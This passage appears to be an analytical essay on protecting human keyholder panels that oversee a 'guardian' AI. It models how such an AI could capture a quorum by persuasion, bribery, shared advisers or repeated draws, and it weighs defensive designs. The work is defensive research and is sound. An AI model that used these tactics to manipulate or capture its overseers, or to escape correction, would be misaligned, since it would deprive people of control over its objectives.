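Some attempts are usually harder to resist than others, and a weakness that captures everyone or no one is an extreme case. In the hospital phishing experiment by Ho and colleagues, some emails fooled far more employees than others. Suppose that three quarters of the guardian's attempts have a 1 in 30 chance of capturing each keyholder and the other quarter have a 3 in 10 chance. The average is still 0.1, but 5-of-9 now fails with probability 0.025 instead of 0.0009, and almost all of that risk comes from the stronger attempts.

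The beta-binomial model extends this idea from two kinds of attempt to a range of them. The guardian's chance of capturing each keyholder varies between situations according to a beta distribution with a given mean and spread. Captures are independent within a situation but correlated across situations, because what makes one keyholder vulnerable usually makes the others vulnerable too.

An urn with 2 red balls and 18 white ones gives exactly the same probabilities for a mean of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.2. Each keyholder in turn draws a ball, and red means that the guardian captures her. She then puts the ball back with five more of the same colour. The first keyholder's chance of capture is 2/20, or 0.1. If she is captured, the second keyholder's chance rises to 7/25, or 0.28, and if both are captured, the third's is 12/30, or 0.4. If the first keyholder resists, the second's chance falls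 to 2/25, or 0.08.

In this model, the probability of failure is 0.048 for 3-of-5 and 0.038 for 5-of-9. The larger group reduces the risk by about a fifth, but would reduce it nearly tenfold if the keyholders were independent. Even a very large group that decides by majority fails with a probability of about 0.023, because that is the probability that the guardian's chance of succeeding with each keyholder exceeds one half.

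A higher threshold still makes forced changes less likely. Under 7-of-9, the guardian forces a change with probability 0.008, compared with 0.038 under the lower threshold and 0.000003 if the keyholders were independent. Shared weaknesses also raise its chance of blocking a change under 7-of-9, from 0.053 to 0.13.

Correlation between keyholders can also work against a strong AI, because it raises the chance that nearly all of them resist. If the AI captures each keyholder with an average probability of 0.6, it defeats a 5-of-9 scheme with probability 0.73 when the keyholders are independent and 0.65 when their correlation is 0.2.

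Political scientists found the same problem in Condorcet's jury theorem, which also assumes independent voters. Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, showed that a majority can still do better than a single voter if the average correlation between votes is low enough. For example, if nine keyholders each have a 70% chance of judging a change correctly, the majority has a 90% chance of being right when their votes are independent. A correlation of 0.2 lowers that to 78%, which is still better than a single keyholder's 70%.

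As a rule of thumb, the average of n votes with correlation ρ varies as much as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Nine keyholders with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore equivalent to about three and a half independent ones, and adding more keyholders at that correlation can't raise the equivalent number above five.

### How closely people repeat each other's mistakes

Nuclear engineers have long needed to estimate how often a second person misses what the first one missed. The standard method comes from a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann, which Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, summarize in one formula. If someone working independently would fail with probability e, then her probability of failing after the previous task has failed is

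a + (1 − a) × e

where a is the degree of dependence. The handbook gives it five levels, from zero to complete. Suppose that each keyholder would miss a misleading definition in an annex with probability 0.1 if she read it independently.

| Dependence | a | Second keyholder misses it if the first did | First two both miss it | Five in a row miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.00001 |
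| Low | 1/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 | 0.00004 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.23 | 0.023 | 0.0003 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.009 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For two keyholders with the same e, a is the correlation between their errors, so the 0.2 in the urn example lies between moderate and high dependence. The models differ when there are three or more keyholders, because the handbook's model takes into account only the task immediately before, while the urn model includes every earlier capture.

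The handbook advises analysts to assume more dependence between people with similar status, training and responsibilities, and between tasks that are close together in time or space. In one of its examples, a man checks his own tax return. If he adds up a column in the same order again, he will probably repeat his mistake, but he may catch it if he starts from the bottom. Waiting a day makes the second addition nearly independent of the first. Waiting helps much less if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, because he is likely to misread it again. Nine keyholders with the same training may likewise all misread an ambiguous annex, even if they study it separately.

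In another example, a technician checks three safety settings with one piece of test equipment. If each setting had an independent 1% chance of error, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But there is also a 1% chance that the technician sets up the equipment incorrectly. The handbook estimates that he then adjusts the first setting without hesitation, but becomes suspicious nine times out of ten when the second also seems wrong. If he doesn't, he adjusts the third as well, so all three are wrong one time in a thousand.

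Yang and Park report that Swain and Guttmann chose these degrees of dependence without a documented basis and recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. In 2021 the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, published a newer model that accounts for how one person's failure changes the context in which others act.

Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate dependence from data, using student operators who started up a simulated reactor. Of the eight pairs of actions they list, the two pairs in the same part of the control interface showed 100% dependence, and the six in different parts showed 20% to 53%. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions. The results may be weak evidence about two different keyholders, but they give some reason to doubt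 that dependence between human checks is usually low.

### Three ways extra safeguards can backfire

Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the article that questioned hiring more nuclear guards, gives three reasons why additional safeguards may make a system less safe. First, an added part can fail in a way that disables all the others. In his example, a spare aircraft engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are catastrophic in this way. If each engine failed on one flight in ten, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the arithmetic simple, the chance of a crash would be 10% with one engine, 8% with two, 12% with three and 15% with four. He notes that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines instead of more.

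An extra keyholder can do similar damage if her infected computer gives the guardian access to everyone's messages. Physical closeness is another danger. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) describes a DC-10 airliner that had several hydraulic lines so that it could safely lose one. They all ran through the same part of the fuselage, and an accident there destroyed them all.

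Sagan's second reason is shirking. Unlike engines, people know that they have backups, and they may take less care because they expect someone else to catch mistakes. Norman gives the example of the Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviewing the spacecraft. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem, though we can't tell from the crash alone whether fewer would have done better.

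The effect of shirking depends heavily on how much each added person reduces everyone's effectiveness. Sagan's model starts with one guard who is 75% effective. Each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn replied that no public data supported this assumption and tried a milder one, in which each added guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. For keyholders looking for a hidden flaw, Bunn's version gives a 92% chance that at least one of five finds it and an 87% chance with nine. If each added keyholder reduces everyone's effectiveness by only 5% of its current value, the chance with nine is 99.8%.

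The third reason is overcompensation, which means taking greater risks because a safeguard exists. Sagan cites research finding that childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. A government might give the guardian wider powers because nine keyholders can correct it. If those keyholders are less independent than the government thinks, the wider powers may add more risk than the keyholders remove.

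*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated all three effects for a guard force. Security at first improved as officials hired more guards, but then fell before reaching its target. The officials could not supervise the new guards properly, so terrorists could more easily place their own people among them. Each fall in security then led to more hiring. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration more harmful. Overcompensation did not lower security by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a common failure. These results depend on the assumption that supervision does not grow with the force. A body that selects and supports its new keyholders as carefully as the first ones could avoid this cycle.

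Sagan's most detailed example of overcompensation is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Each joint in its booster rockets had a second rubber O-ring in case the first leaked. The night before the launch, four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, at first supported postponing it because of the cold. An official from NASA's Marshall center reminded them of the second O-ring, and all four changed their minds. They had not considered that the cold would stiffen both O-rings.

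The managers were backups for one another, much as the seals were, but one argument changed all their votes. The second seal did exist, so they were not deceived about the design.

### What keyholders may have in common

A shared professional culture may partly explain the Challenger decision. Sagan cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account, in which engineers and managers shared rules about what counted as evidence of danger. The engineers who warned about the cold lacked the data these rules required, so the managers approved the launch unanimously. Sagan thinks this account doesn't explain why nobody asked for more time. Either way, adding a fifth manager with the same training would probably not have changed the decision. If nine keyholders all accept the same kind of safety test as proof, an AI that can pass it by behaving well in trials can persuade all nine with the same argument.

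Keyholders recruited in similar ways can share weaknesses even if they think differently. If five work for universities with the same funder, a promise to that funder may influence all five. If five live in one country, a single law or frightened government can put pressure on all of them. A single leaked list can also expose many people, as happened to cryptocurrency owners in France. It is easy to count how many keyholders share an employer or a country, but much harder to see shared friendships, mentors and old debts.

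Recruiting keyholders from different backgrounds may not make them respond differently to persuasion. Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) uses survey experiments to argue that when people on opposite sides of a political issue receive the same information, their views usually shift in the same direction and by about the same amount. They continue to disagree because they started with different views. If this also holds for keyholders, a panel split evenly between left and right could be about as easy to persuade as a panel from one side.

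Later experiments with AI persuaders by Hackenburg, Costello and their colleagues broadly fit this view, since participants' knowledge and education made little difference to the results. But individuals differed a great deal, and a minority of Costello's participants changed their views by more than three times the average. Groups can therefore have similar averages even when their members respond very differently, and nine people will not usually all respond in the same way.

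Keyholders are more likely to be persuaded together when some messages are much more persuasive than others. An unusually good argument may work on conservatives and progressives, engineers and lawyers, because they share the same human habits of thought. The guardian could also test many arguments and save the best for the vote, which would be equivalent to using the most successful phishing email. Diversity of opinion would still help, since some keyholders would start out too strongly opposed for the argument to change their votes.

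A shared interface is a more direct cause of correlated errors. Bybit's signers all used the same altered website, so each extra signature added little security. Yang and Park also found high dependence between actions in the same part of an interface, but Bybit is stronger evidence because several different people made the mistake. A shared display is also one of the easier common causes to find, since an engineer can list the equipment each keyholder uses.

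A shared AI adviser is worse, because it affects what the keyholders believe as well as what they see. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, replacing a helpful assistant with a manipulative one raised the rate of harmful purchase decisions from about 30% to about 60%. If nine keyholders made mistakes independently at these rates, at least five would be wrong 10% of the time with the helpful adviser and 73% of the time with the manipulative one. Doubling each person's error rate makes a mistaken majority about seven times as likely. Buying a product matters much less than changing an AI's objectives, so the rates themselves don't carry over, but the amplification does. It appears whenever one adviser moves everyone's error rate from below the share of keyholders required for a decision to above it.

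Keyholders whom the guardian has already captured can also influence the others. The AI-coached debaters were about three quarters as persuasive as the AI itself. A keyholder who sincerely repeats the guardian's arguments may therefore keep much of their persuasive effect, and her colleagues probably trust her more than they trust the guardian. Suppose the guardian has captured two of nine keyholders and needs three of the other seven. If each of the seven has a 0.1 chance of giving in, the guardian succeeds with probability 0.026. If the two captured keyholders' support raises that chance to 0.3, the probability of success rises to 0.35.

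Ghaffarzadegan describes pluralistic ignorance, in which people assume that nothing is wrong because nobody else looks concerned. Nine keyholders could each have a small doubt about an amendment and keep quiet because the other eight seem satisfied.

Seven identical votes might come from a sound argument, a common adviser, or two captured keyholders who convinced five colleagues, and the voting record doesn't show which. The remedy depends on the cause. If influence spreads in discussion, keyholders can write down their views before they meet, but this doesn't help if they have all read the same false summary. Giving them separate summaries can help with that, but not with an argument that appeals to everyone.

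### Chainflip: 100 shares out of 150

A recent theft shows that a high signing threshold can offer little protection when every key share depends on the same software. According to White, who keeps a public record of cryptocurrency failures, Chainflip, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies across blockchains, had 150 validators. Each was supposed to hold only part of the signing key, and a signature required 100 of them. On 21 November 2026, a thief still produced valid signatures and took about $12.6 million, almost everything in two of the network's vaults.

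Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. The thief had registered as a new validator the previous day. The account never joined the active group, but registration was enough for the existing validators' computers to accept connections from it. The investigation indicates that the thief then exploited a flaw in third-party networking software to run programs on those computers and copy the key shares. Chainflip says some steps are not yet fully confirmed.

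If each of the 150 computers had been vulnerable with an independent probability of 50%, the thief would have had only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of reaching 100 shares. If the preliminary explanation is right, the vulnerabilities were not independent, because the validators used the same library. Someone who found the flaw could reuse it on the next computer, so capturing 100 shares would have taken little more ingenuity than capturing one. Issuing new shares regularly protects against slow theft but does little against a weakness that exposes them all within a day. Chainflip replaced its key every three days, according to White, but the first theft came less than 20 hours after the thief registered.

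Two automatic warnings also failed together. Chainflip's monitor detected both thefts within minutes and posted warnings to an internal channel, but the company was still evaluating the monitor and had not connected it to the system that alerts staff, so the second warning was no more likely to reach them than the first.

Nobody captured the people who ran the validators. Keyholders also differ from one another, unlike identical copies of a program, so an argument that convinces one may fail with the next. Still, in the theft, the size of the quorum gave almost no information about its strength. The number of different weaknesses an attacker had to find, apparently one, was a more useful measure.

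### Checks that fail together

Even keyholders with different backgrounds, equipment and advisers may all be unable to understand the guardian well enough to judge it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that institutions for controlling power assume that those who govern and those who oversee them have roughly equal understanding. The paper is about an AI with authority in government, but a panel of keyholders relies on the same assumption.

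Rost uses central banks to show how oversight normally works. A central bank must explain itself in public and answer questions from legislators, and politicians can replace its leaders. These checks are largely independent, so if the bank's published reasoning is obscure, legislators can still question its governor or appoint a new one. Their own economists can tell whether inflation is on target, so legislators don't need to know as much as the bank does.

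All three checks rely on overseers who can judge performance for themselves. If an AI is too far ahead for anyone to do this, overseers can no longer learn from its explanations, questioning it only produces more of them, and nobody knows when to replace it. The AI may even be the only one able to tell whether a measure of success still reflects what people care about. Rost assumes that the AI is at least trying to carry out its mandate, so the argument does not depend on deception, though deception would make matters worse.

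Suppose the keyholders check each request in three ways: an outside critic, a series of trials, and a long interview with the guardian. Each check misses a harmful change 20% of the time. If the checks are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.008. But suppose one harmful change in ten is beyond anyone's understanding, so every check misses it, while the earlier figures hold for the rest. The probability that all three checks miss a harmful change is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 0.107. Adding more checks of this kind cannot bring it below 0.1, just as adding keyholders could not bring the earlier risk below q.

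The size of that share depends on why people fail to understand the AI's reasoning. Rost distinguishes opacity, where better tools could make the reasoning visible, from incomprehensibility, where people could see all of it and still not follow it. Tools would make the checks more independent again in the first case but not in the second. Keyholders can also judge a change without following the reasoning behind it. They can often see that an amendment removes a permission, and the people who own a hospital network can tell whether the guardian shut it down.

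One reply to this argument is that people can design diversity into a system. Rost accepts this for some failures. Relying on a single AI is a design problem, and several AI systems with different objectives might check one another. The paper draws on Elinor Ostrom's work on polycentric governance, in which many separate bodies share authority so that they are less likely to fail together.

Using several independent advisers can reduce the risk substantially. If one adviser serves all nine keyholders and has a 0.02 chance of misleading all of them, and each keyholder otherwise fails independently with probability p = 0.1, a 5-of-9 rule fails with probability 0.021. If three independent advisers, each with the same 0.02 chance, serve three keyholders each, the probability falls to 0.009. It becomes more likely that at least one adviser goes wrong, but a single bad adviser can mislead only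 three keyholders, which is too few for a quorum.

However, the advisers need to have different weaknesses. Three systems from different companies may have learned from much the same data, so a guardian that can fool one may be able to fool all of them. The advisers might also cooperate with the guardian. In either case, the three would amount to only one safeguard. Rost leaves open whether any design can keep the checks independent once the gap in ability is very large.

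Institutions also find it hard to add diversity after a disaster. Rost describes how, before the 2008 financial crisis, fragmented supervision, thin capital reserves and the lack of anyone watching the whole system worsened one another's effects. Governments responded with new bodies and rules, but the interests that had shaped the old system also limited the reforms. Keyholders who discover that they all depend on the guardian only after it has captured a quorum may also no longer have the votes to change that.

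## Measures that make a quorum harder to capture

The best time to protect a quorum is before the first vote, while designers can still decide who the keyholders are, how the guardian AI may talk to them and what their votes can change. Most protective measures have drawbacks, often making a justified correction slower or easier to block.

### Choosing and replacing keyholders

IANA chooses the keyholders of the internet's root zone so that the group is diverse in geography, culture, skills, experience and perspective. It also replaces them slowly, retiring at most one keyholder for long service at each scheduled ceremony, starting with whoever has served longest.

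Replacing keyholders regularly would weaken the guardian's long relationships with them and eventually remove any captured keyholder. But if one of nine left every six months, replacing all nine would take four and a half years. New members also know less about the guardian, and whoever appoints them becomes a target. If keyholders elected their own successors by majority, five captured keyholders could choose the next one.

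A general preference for diversity is hard to check, so a numerical limit may work better. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) describes one for rollups, which are networks that process transactions separately and record the results on the Ethereum blockchain. An automatic proof system normally decides which results are valid. At an intermediate stage of development, six of the eight members of a security council can overrule the proof system, and at least three members must come from outside the organization behind the rollup. The organization's own people can therefore hold at most five seats, which is too few to overrule the system alone, but any three of them can block the council from overruling it.

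Under a 5-of-9 rule, allowing at most four keyholders from any one country, employer or funder would prevent those four from forcing or blocking a change on their own. Under an 8-of-9 rule, any two keyholders can block a change, so no two could share a country, employer or funder. Limits on shared training and sources of information would also help, but each extra limit excludes some qualified people.

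### Drawing keyholders by lot

A lottery makes it harder to capture keyholders in advance. Suppose nine people are drawn at random from a pool of 90 qualified people to decide each request, and five votes are enough to approve it. If the panel were fixed, the guardian could control it by bribing five members. With the lottery, the chance that five bribed people in the pool are all drawn is about 3 in a million. Even with 20 captured people in the pool, the guardian gets a quorum only 2.3% of the time, and it would need to capture 45 for an even chance.

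The lottery does little against a guardian that is equally likely to persuade anyone, because it can wait for the draw and then work on persuading the nine people chosen. The lottery also offers less protection if the guardian can repeat a request and get a new panel each time. With a 2.3% chance per draw, 30 independent draws give it a 51% chance of at least one favourable panel. The rules could therefore bar a rejected request from returning for a year, as long as this doesn't delay corrections. Someone other than the guardian has to run the draw.

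A pool of 90 is expensive to train and protect. If each member has five close relatives, 540 people may need protection from threats. Drawing the panel on the day of the vote would leave it little time to study the request, so it may be better to draw the panel a few weeks early and limit its contact with the guardian until the vote.

### Limiting contact with the guardian

Fewer conversations give the guardian fewer chances to capture a keyholder. If each conversation has an independent 0.1 chance of succeeding, cutting the number per keyholder from eight to two lowers the risk that the guardian captures at least five of nine keyholders from 0.67 to 0.016.

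Keyholders could put their questions in writing and have the guardian send the same short answer to all nine. Critics could then check the text, and the guardian couldn't tell keyholders different things or tailor its arguments to each person. Preventing tailoring may matter less than expected. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, gave an AI persuader information about people's personalities and knowledge but detected no effect on its success. With only 120 participants, the study may have missed a real effect.

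A shared answer can also mislead all nine keyholders at once, and keyholders lose some of the back-and-forth that helps people understand a complex system. The guardian may still reach them through colleagues, relatives or the news, and these routes are harder to record than a direct conversation.

### Delays and the right to withdraw

ENS, a service that gives readable names to blockchain addresses, waits two days before putting each approved proposal into effect. ENS (2026) explains that the wait gives people time to inspect what the proposal will do. In 2023, voters at another blockchain project, Tornado Cash, approved a program that had looked legitimate during review. Its behaviour changed after the vote and gave an attacker control.

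A delay also lets keyholders change their minds. Suppose five of the nine keyholders have approved a request, and each has an independent 0.3 chance of withdrawing during the delay. The chance that all five approvals remain is only 17%. But if all nine have approved, the chance that at least five approvals remain is 90%, so the guardian can guard against withdrawals by winning more votes than it needs. Persuasion might fade during a delay of several months, as it did in the British policy experiments, but only if the guardian could not renew it.

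A delay helps only if somebody can use it to stop a malicious change. A post on Goverland, a platform for DAO governance, describes an arrangement on the Arbitrum network in which seven of twelve members could make a change after a delay, and a larger majority of the same twelve was supposed to stop a malicious one. Once seven had agreed, only five were left to object, so the higher threshold added no protection.

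The *Stages update* from L2BEAT, an organization that monitors rollups, describes a similar problem. In one rollup, reversing a false result required ten of thirteen council members to act within seven days. An insider able to submit such a result could prevent its reversal by bribing four members to do nothing. If all thirteen had to agree, bribing one would be enough. A delay therefore works best when only a few people need to act to stop a change.

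Delays hold up corrections as well as mistakes, so keyholders could let restrictions on the guardian take effect immediately and delay only extensions of its powers.

### A pause that one person can call

Buterin proposes letting any single council member delay withdrawals from a rollup by one or two weeks, which gives the others time to assemble. The rollup Kinto let any one of eight council members dispute a false result. According to L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update*, the system was unsafe only if all eight refused.

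Even if the guardian has an independent 0.6 chance of capturing each of nine keyholders, it has only a 0.01 chance of capturing all nine, so at least one will very likely remain free. She still has to notice the danger, and her colleagues have to use the pause to get an independent check. Otherwise they will probably repeat the same vote a week later.

The rules could let any keyholder pause a proposal for a week, with only one pause per proposal so that several captured keyholders couldn't pause it in turn. A captured keyholder could then only delay a correction, whereas a permanent veto for each keyholder would turn 5-of-9 into 9-of-9 and let her block every correction. Even if she used the pause first, her colleagues would still get the extra week.

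L2BEAT considers it more robust to let anybody raise a dispute, but notes that the proof system Kinto used was vulnerable to severe delaying attacks. AI keyholders face the same tradeoff. Giving thousands of people the right to pause would make it more likely that somebody raises the alarm, but also easier for the guardian to find somebody who raises a false one.

### Limited and reversible powers

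The ENS security council can cancel a proposal that is waiting to take effect, but it cannot use that power to write or edit proposals or to spend the treasury. If an attacker captured the council, the main danger would be obstruction. ENS acknowledges that a captured council could cancel every proposal, including one to remove it, so the council's power expires after two years unless the voters extend it.

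In 2026, ENS raised the number of council members needed for a cancellation from four of eight to five. The draft *Proposal for a New Security Council* describes this as a way to make political use of the veto harder, with more friction in genuine emergencies as an accepted tradeoff. If an attacker has an independent 0.1 chance of capturing each member, the change lowers the chance of a forced cancellation from 0.005 to 0.0004. It also raises the chance that the attacker can block a justified cancellation from 0.0004 to 0.005.

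Keyholders could make any extension of an AI's powers temporary, for example by having it lapse after 30 days unless a second panel, drawn by lot, renews it. If the AI has an independent 0.1 chance of capturing each panel, its chance of capturing both and winning a lasting extension is 0.01. An AI that captured the first panel could still do irreversible damage in the first 30 days, or use its new powers to influence the second panel.

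Keyholders need more power when the system they oversee is less trustworthy. Buterin illustrates this with a model in which each council member has an independent 10% chance of failing. A 4-of-7 council with full control fails 0.27% of the time. A 6-of-8 council has a 0.002% chance of forcing a wrong result by itself, but a 3.8% chance of being unable to correct a faulty proof system. On these figures, 6-of-8 is safer than 4-of-7 if the proof system has less than about a 7% chance of being faulty. Giving the council no power is safest only if that chance is below about 1 in 41,000.

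Buterin notes that shared weaknesses among the members strengthen the case for limiting their power. The comparison with AI is rough, because the standard of correctness is much clearer for a proof system than for an AI's objectives. Still, it suggests that designers who are unsure about those objectives should avoid making them too hard to correct.

### AI advisers for the keyholders

Keyholders may need another AI to warn them when the guardian is manipulating them. The main argument for such an adviser is that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing it. Suppose the guardian drafts 20 replies to a keyholder's question, predicts how each would affect her, and sends the one most likely to make her refuse an amendment. An equally capable adviser could make the same prediction and warn her.

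But the adviser sees only the reply the guardian sent, not the 19 it discarded. It can predict that the reply will push her towards refusal, but an honest reply might do the same. A run of such replies would be stronger evidence, though how strong depends on the amendment. If honest replies favoured refusal half the time, ten in a row would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. If the amendment was bad and 90% of honest replies favoured refusal, ten in a row would happen 35% of the time. The adviser therefore needs its own view of the amendment to interpret the pattern. On a question about values, it may be that neither AI can tell a good argument from a bad one.

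Experiments with current models suggest that warnings from a second AI can help people resist manipulation. Wachowiak and colleagues had people make decisions such as whom to hire and whether to give a coding assistant access to their files. An AI with a hidden goal steered them to the choice it favored 65.4% of the time. This fell to 30.4% when a weaker model watched the conversation and sent the person private warnings. If these were the guardian's chances with each keyholder, independently, the warnings would lower the risk that a 5-of-9 quorum fails from 0.83 to 0.10.

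Wachowiak and colleagues also simulated thousands of conversations with AI models in place of the people. The persuaders succeeded 34.7% of the time without an adviser, 13.5% with the weakest advisers and 10.8% with advisers as capable as themselves. The adviser may not need to match the guardian, at least when the gap in capability is no larger than that between small and large models of the same family.

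Other research gives less reason to think an adviser can recognize manipulation from text alone. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested live warnings on 488 people who were getting advice from a manipulative AI. The warnings reduced the shift in people's beliefs by 78%, but the warnings were based on the manipulator's own plan, which a real adviser would not have. Two human judges who tried to identify the tactics from the conversation agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier given the same task hardly agreed with them at all.

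The two results are compatible. An adviser can notice that somebody is pushing a bad investment without naming the psychological tactic, especially if it can compare the expected returns. Keyholders deciding how much power an AI should have often won't have such figures.

Warnings can also change what people do without making them more aware of manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced how often people followed steered recommendations, from 71.7% to 53.7%. Yet 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Briefings beforehand and warnings that required a written response had no significant effect. An adviser that warns a keyholder may therefore make her harder to capture but no more likely to report an attempt. She may also follow the adviser without understanding why, which would be dangerous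 if the guardian had captured the adviser.

#### Advisers with the same flaws

An adviser capable enough to understand the guardian may be less independent of it, because the two may make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

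The formula for dependence between two people's errors also applies to two advisers. If each accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 3.3%. Lowering each adviser's error rate to 7% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 2.8%. More accurate advisers may therefore help more than advisers from different companies.

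Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similar pattern when they inferred the judgements of 15 models from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the judgements were inferred by another method, that share rose slightly.

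Adding more AI advisers may not help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much independent information as two, and the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At that correlation, three advisers are worth about 1.2 independent ones. This matters for keyholders because predicting an amendment's effects is a kind of forecasting.

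#### A new target and more false alarms

An adviser used by all nine keyholders is also an attractive target. Suppose it has a 2% chance of falling under the guardian's control, in which case the guardian captures everyone. The adviser would still lower the risk of a captured quorum from 0.83 to 0.12 if the guardian were as successful as the persuader in the study by Wachowiak and colleagues. But if the guardian had only a 0.1 chance of capturing each keyholder, the adviser would add more risk than it removed. Advisers are therefore most useful when the guardian is very persuasive.

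Keyholders can reduce this danger by limiting what the adviser may do. It could mark a suspicious passage and explain the concern in a sentence, but not recommend how to vote. If all nine keyholders and outside experts could read a log of its warnings, they could more easily notice if the warnings always favoured the guardian.

Honest advisers also give false alarms. In the human experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, the adviser lowered the success rate of helpful AIs by an average of 8.6 percentage points. When people were choosing whom to hire, it sometimes flagged honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. Suppose each keyholder would approve a sound amendment with probability 0.8, and false alarms lower this by the same 8.6 points, to 0.714. The amendment's chance of passing then falls from 0.98 to 0.92 under a 5-of-9 rule, and from 0.44 to 0.22 under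 an 8-of-9 rule.

### Choosing between 5-of-9, 8-of-9 and 9-of-9

The next table compares three thresholds, where p is the guardian's independent chance of capturing each keyholder. The bribery prices use Dal Bó's model with pivotal bribes and assume that each keyholder loses 10 if the wrong outcome wins and 1 if she votes for it. The last row assumes that each keyholder has a 5% chance of losing her key before the vote.

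| Danger | 5-of-9 | 8-of-9 | 9-of-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced change, p = 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.00000008 | 0.000000001 |
| Blocked correction, p = 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Forced change, p = 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Blocked correction, p = 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.996 | over 0.999 |
| Price of bribing keyholders to force a change | 6 | 9 | 99 |
| Price of bribing keyholders to block a correction | 6 | 3 | 2 |
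| Too many lost keys for any change | 0.00003 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

Raising the threshold from 5-of-9 to 8-of-9 makes a forced change far less likely if the guardian relies on persuasion, but it raises the price of forcing a change by bribery only from 6 to 9. Requiring unanimity makes bribery expensive, but a single lost key then blocks every change.

If a quorum needs every keyholder, one lost key can block it, as happened to the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) in 2025. The IACR had given each of three trustees part of the key needed to count the votes in its leadership election. After voting closed on 16 November, two trustees provided their parts, but the third had lost his, and nobody could decrypt the result. The IACR called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" (Turner, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*). It cancelled the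 election and began a new one on 21 November.

The IACR wanted to make sure that no two trustees could collude. According to heise online's *WTF*, it apparently considered this a much greater risk than locking itself out. If each trustee had a 5% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 rule would fail 14% of the time and a 2-of-3 rule less than 1%. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the IACR switched to 2-of-3 for the new election. The lower threshold tolerates one lost key but allows two trustees to collude.

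The IACR could ask its members to vote again. But if nine keyholders had to be unanimous and one lost her key, they might be unable to approve any change, even a lower threshold, and the guardian would keep its old objectives. A captured keyholder could also pretend to have lost her key.

Removing inactive keyholders would help, but the guardian could exploit it to reduce the number of approvals needed. Lewellen, in a guide for the security company OpenZeppelin, describes a program that removes unresponsive members from the council of Optimism, a rollup, and keeps the approval threshold at 75%. With nine keyholders, a change would need seven approvals. If threats drove four keyholders away, it would need only four approvals from the remaining five. Setting a minimum number of approvals would prevent this, but too many departures could then block every change.

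Keyholders don't have to use the same threshold for every change. Extending the guardian's powers could require eight of nine approvals, and temporarily restricting them only three. If the guardian has an independent 10% chance of capturing each keyholder, it has about a 1 in 12 million chance of forcing an extension and about a 3 in a million chance of getting the seven refusals it needs to block a restriction. Separate thresholds avoid the usual trade-off, in which a higher threshold makes a change harder to force but easier to block.

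Three mistaken or captured keyholders could then switch off protection that people need, which an outside attacker might want. Someone also has to decide which changes count as restrictions, and a new set of objectives may restrict the guardian in some ways and free it in others. For such mixed changes, 5-of-9 is the most balanced of the three thresholds.

### How capable an AI these measures could withstand

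People disagree about how much protection such measures can give. The most optimistic view is that if keyholders can only restrict the guardian, capturing all nine gives it no new powers, however persuasive it is, as long as the program that enforces the limits works. But captured keyholders could still refuse to correct the guardian. A mandate that expires unless renewed would make such refusals less useful to it, but a guardian that could capture everyone could also get the mandate renewed.

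Others expect the measures to work only while the difference in ability is modest. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models play four games in which one tries to escape another's oversight. They estimated how well a weaker overseer could control a system 400 points above it on the Elo scale. A chess player with that lead is expected to score about ten points out of eleven.

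Even when intermediate systems could help bridge this difference in ability, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7% for a debate between two AIs in front of a judge, and between 9% and 14% for the other games, which involved hidden flaws in code, a simulated escape and the party game Mafia. The rates fell further for stronger systems. In the debates, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters, so the kind of oversight matters as well as the difference in ability. However, two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

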